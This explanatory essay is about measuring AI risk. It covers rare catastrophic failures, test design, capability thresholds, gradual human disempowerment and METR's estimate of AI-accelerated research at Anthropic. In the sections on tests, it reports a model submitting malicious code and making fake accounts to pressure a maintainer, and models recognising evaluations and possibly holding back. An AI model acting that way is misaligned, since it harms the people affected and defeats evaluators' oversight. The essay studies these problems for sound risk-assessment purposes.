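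The hardest objection is that nobody knows what a technology will do before it launches, and by the time they find out, people may depend on it too much to change it. This is the *Collingridge dilemma*, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A comparison can also disappear quickly, as it did on the petition site. Australia got the tool after eleven weeks, and by early 2026 Change.org no longer offered some visitors a way to start a petition without AI.

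Delaying a system's launch in a few places often lets assessors learn its effects in time to act, while giving up little of its benefit. Suppose a system is expected to bring benefits worth 100 a year across ten similar regions. Holding it back in one region for a year gives up about 10. If there is a 5% chance that the system does net harm of 100 a year, and comparing the regions would reveal this four years sooner, the delay prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 400 = 20, twice the benefit given up. This works only if the harm shows up within a year. For harm that takes decades, assessors have to track early steps in the causal path, such as how often trainees work without AI, and act before they can be sure of the outcome.

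## Which approach fits the risks of advanced AI

Some possible harms from advanced AI would come too suddenly for a staggered launch to reveal them in time. For example, a model might help someone release a dangerous virus after millions of harmless uses. Other harms would develop too slowly for a staggered launch to reveal. Without any accident, people might hand over work and decisions to AI for decades until they had little say in how their societies ran.

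### One disaster in a billion uses

Suppose that two systems each fail about once in a million uses, at a cost of 1 each time. The second also has a one-in-a-billion chance per use of causing a loss of a billion. The expected harm per use is

first system: 0.000001 × 1 = 0.000001

second system: 0.000001 + 0.000000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1.000001

The second system does about a million times more expected harm, although its failure rate is only 0.1% higher.

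Ten million tests would almost certainly not reveal the difference. Each system would have about ten ordinary failures, and the second would have only a 1% chance of producing a disaster. If an evaluator initially thought a system was equally likely to be either kind, ten million tests without a disaster would lower their estimate of the chance that it was the dangerous one only from 50% to 49.75%. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a disaster rate above one in a billion would take three billion tests.

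In the sum H = V × r + S, this rare loss belongs to r, the average harm per use. A per-use comparison therefore uses the right quantity if it compares harm instead of failures, but nobody can measure that quantity by counting. A whole-deployment assessment has the same problem. At 100 million uses a year, the dangerous system has about a 10% chance of a disaster each year, so a one-year study would probably find only ordinary errors, and it could detect the danger only after a disaster had happened.

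Comparing AI with a human baseline doesn't help much either. People make small mistakes at a measurable rate, but hardly anyone can cause a billion-dollar loss in an afternoon. One person's mistakes also don't spread through thousands of copies, as an AI agent's can.

The example also assumes that somebody knows the one-in-a-billion figure. If the true figure were one in a trillion, the expected loss from disasters would still be a thousand times the harm from ordinary failures. The two would be equal only at one in a thousand trillion. No feasible number of tests could distinguish these figures. A critic can fairly object that people could condemn any technology by inventing a probability. The estimate therefore needs other support, such as evidence that the system can cause the disaster and that the safeguards against it could fail.

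### Tests that a model can recognise

The 3/n rule assumes that tests are a fair sample of real use. A driving test is not a fair sample of someone's driving, because the learner knows the examiner is watching, and tests of AI can have a similar problem. In a November 2026 note listed in METR's *Notes*, researchers found that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as intended, from tests of capability, which check what it can do.

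Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. If it passes 1,000 tests without a failure, only 100 of them are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate there rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises every test, even an unlimited number of tests can't set an upper bound. Evaluators seldom know what share of tests a model recognises, because it can recognise one without mentioning it.

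Improvements in test results are hard to interpret. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less, but also said more often that they were being tested. The newer models may behave better in general, or only when they recognise a test.

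More realistic tests would help, but tests that involve real people and software can do damage. The institute says this one did none. Monitoring ordinary use gives an even more representative sample and can catch small warning signs, but it would find a disaster too late to prevent it.

### What capability thresholds leave out

These problems help explain why developers' safety policies rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a company has committed to further steps, such as stronger safeguards. The policies depend on whether a model could cause a disaster, which is much easier to test than how often it would. If a model can complete a dangerous task in one attempt out of 20, 60 attempts have about a 95% chance of revealing that ability. If a model really lacks an ability that a disaster requires, it can't cause that disaster however it behaves.

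Failing to find an ability is weaker evidence than finding one, because the evaluators may have given the model poor tools or too few attempts, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Benchmarks stop being informative once models solve nearly every problem in them. The title of a November 2026 METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

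A threshold also leaves out how likely a model is to use its abilities. Two models could be equally good at breaking into a bank, but only one might ever try it without being asked. Nor does a threshold account for how widely people use a model. A model too weak to cross any threshold could still write most of a country's job applications or settle most of its benefits claims.

A model's developer usually decides whether it has crossed the threshold. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI-accelerated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the section's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

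For slow harms, there may be no single model to test. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk that involves many systems and has no single defining event. Managing it would therefore depend largely on how societies adopt AI and support people who lose their jobs.

### How people could lose influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose influence over their societies even if AI improves only gradually and no system tries to seize power. Markets, states and culture serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these institutions can't work without human labour and thought. In a later post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit says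 that this need for people is most of the reason civilisation serves human interests at all.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP is paid to workers. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because someone needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, the money will no longer go to workers. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to faster rivals. People will also have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon do, which will make them easier to replace.

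Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gave states a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. States that depend on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could become less responsive too. It might also replace many soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to carry out an order, with AI.

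Ideas have also needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write and recommend material could keep such a belief in circulation anyway. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls it a great point that culture no longer has to keep people productive, or even alive, once AI makes human labour obsolete.

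People might try to use one institution to repair another, but this can move the problem instead of solving it. If workers lose their wages, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues use *absolute disempowerment* for cases where people struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. In *relative disempowerment*, people may stay rich but lose their share of influence. Suppose workers receive 60% of an economy of 100 units. If AI quadruples the economy and their share falls to 20%, they receive 80 units instead of 60. They can buy a third more, but the share of the economy that responds to their spending has fallen by two-thirds.

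A per-use comparison would show no problem, because every AI system in this scenario could do exactly what its user asked. A whole-deployment assessment would also miss the change if it counted only injuries and incomes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring influence directly, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

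Disempowerment could begin while people still hold all the jobs. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of this in conversations with Claude, argues that people will compete against human-AI teams before they compete against AI working alone. If managers who accept an AI's judgements without question do better in business than those who think for themselves, important decisions may stop reflecting what anyone values.

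### Whether people would stop it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual catastrophe contain only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out meaningful opposition, but in reality people organise, fight back and change course. People already do this with AI, as the Fields medallists' declaration and the campaign over New York's robotaxis show.

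Kulveit and colleagues expect some resistance, but argue that companies would spend part of their growing wealth on changing laws and public opinion, and that a state with enough AI could predict protests and shut them down. This answers late resistance better than early resistance, because people who still have jobs and votes can act before companies and states have built up those powers. But Jedlička doesn't show that early resistance would succeed. He expects conflict to make the future less predictable, and thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval. His objection is a good reason to doubt any forecast of smooth decline, but it doesn't imply that people are safe.

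*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether institutions now serve people well enough for people to correct mistakes, as the gradual disempowerment argument assumes. If they don't, the conclusions that depend on this assumption need to be reconsidered. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that some mechanisms keep institutions partly in line with what people want. That is enough to argue that AI could weaken those mechanisms, but not to measure a decline, which requires a baseline. They admit that they lack an external reference point for one.

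The best-known alternative view comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people will stay in control. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a commercial tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

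Some of the evidence in "AI as Normal Technology" is out of date. The paper cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That was before AI agents could finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. But the paper's main argument does not depend on such figures. It argues that however fast AI methods improve, their effects depend on how quickly people and organisations change.

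Slow adoption alone would not refute Kulveit and colleagues, because the scenario they describe is gradual. Their main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about what people will do once AI can do most of today's work. Narayanan and Kapoor think automated tasks will become cheap and people will move on to other tasks, with controlling AI taking up more and more of their jobs. They also expect governments to regulate new dangers as they appear, as American regulators did when they limited automated trading after the 2010 "flash crash". Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI, unlike earlier machines, may be better than people at the new tasks too, and that anyone who pays for careful human control will lose out to competitors.

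Researchers could test part of this by following companies that keep people in charge and similar companies that do not. If the first group stayed competitive for several years, competition would be a weaker threat to human control than Kulveit and colleagues fear. The researchers would have to check that people were still making the decisions, because an employment survey would count even the benefits officials who stopped overruling their software as supervisors.

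### METR's measurement at Anthropic

AI use could spread fastest in AI research, because the company that builds a model can start using it at once. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure AI's effect on Anthropic's research as a whole, which no test of a single answer could show.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made this estimate. Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but the team did not try those models itself.

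Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the estimates varied widely.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
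| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that included other companies' models | 1.4 |

A one-time jump followed by progress at the old pace could have explained the results from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this explanation fails once unreleased models are included. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

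METR had no comparison company, so it had to estimate AI's share of the change by comparing Anthropic before and after, as in the Polish colonoscopy study. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one risk of this method is that an unusually slow period beforehand would exaggerate the change. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies that without AI it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace.

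In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. This is six times the estimated effect on the company's progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how both figures could be right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If growth in computing power does not speed up, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model gives these equal weight:

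speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, going two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last. The agreement with the polls supports this calculation only weakly, since staff voted with emoji reactions and the equal weights are an assumption. But the calculation shows why a large gain on each task can become a much smaller gain for a whole organisation.

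It is uncertain whether the acceleration will continue. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back, but that such a shortage could still slow it later. METR saw no obvious bottleneck ahead, but Anthropic removed the details of that analysis from the public report.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. The reason for the redactions is plausible, but they prevent the kind of independent recount that critics carried out on Waymo's crashes. The public evidence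 shows that progress has probably sped up, but it supports the figure of two much less strongly, and readers have to take the 80% largely on trust.

The result matters because one of Anthropic's thresholds depends on it. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that progress had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold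 for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

METR published its review 113 days after 15 July. If the pace of progress had doubled, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in more than seven months. Faster research isn't harmful in itself and may bring benefits sooner, but it leaves outsiders less time to assess each model before the next one is in use.

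### Acting before the evidence is complete

Per-use testing is especially useful against sudden catastrophes because it can stop a dangerous system before anyone deploys it. Engineers can also use it to study events too rare to count. Suppose a disaster happens only if someone makes a certain dangerous request and two safeguards both miss it. One use in 1,000 involves such a request, and each safeguard misses one such request in 1,000. If their misses are independent, one use in a billion leads to disaster. Testers could estimate each safeguard's miss rate with several thousand staged requests instead of billions of ordinary uses.

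The safeguards may share a weakness, however. If their misses have a correlation of 0.1, both fail on

0.001² + 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0001

of dangerous requests, which makes a disaster about 100 times as likely. Testers could discover this by sending the same requests to both safeguards. With 30,000 requests, they would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one double failure. The method works only for disasters that someone has thought of, and only if the AI does not treat staged requests differently from real ones. Within those limits, it is a much better guide to catastrophic risk than an overall failure rate.

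Narayanan and Kapoor argue against taking drastic measures based on a forecast of uncontrollable superintelligence, because such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

No test of requests and safeguards could detect citizens losing control over a government. Assessors have to study the whole deployment to detect this, but useful evidence may arrive only when the change is hard to reverse. Suppose that a tax office with 1,000 trained officials hands their work to AI and stops hiring. If 12% of the remaining officials leave each year, 528 are left after five years and 464 after six. If the office needs 500 to work without AI, it loses the ability to do so during the sixth year. Even an excellent four-year study would come too late if two years of political argument followed it.

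Some changes may also come with little warning in the obvious figures. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ people and AI, firms reduce their share of human workers gradually if mixing people and machines works best. But if mixed firms do worse than all-human and all-machine firms, the all-human firms can disappear suddenly once machine production becomes cheaper. Suppose that human firms make a product for 100, while the cost for AI firms starts at 150 and falls by 10% a year. Employment figures would look healthy for three years while the human firms were cheaper, but in the fourth year the AI firms' cost would fall to about 98. Assessors who tracked costs as well as jobs would be able to anticipate the change.

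Assessors can also track how hard a change would be to undo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence and the permanent absence of any realistic way to restore it. Assessors can look for the second condition long before they can prove the first. The tax office, for example, could count its trained officials every year and use a fall to 600 as the threshold for action in the six-part procedure. After that, hiring 60 people a year would keep the number above 500, because 12% of 500 is 60.

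Keeping 500 officials would halve the savings the office had hoped to make on staff. That could be worth the money in tax collection, the courts and the police, where a government that could not take back control would be in serious trouble, but probably not in routine translation. The officials could also check the AI's tax assessments, which would recover some of the cost and keep them in practice.
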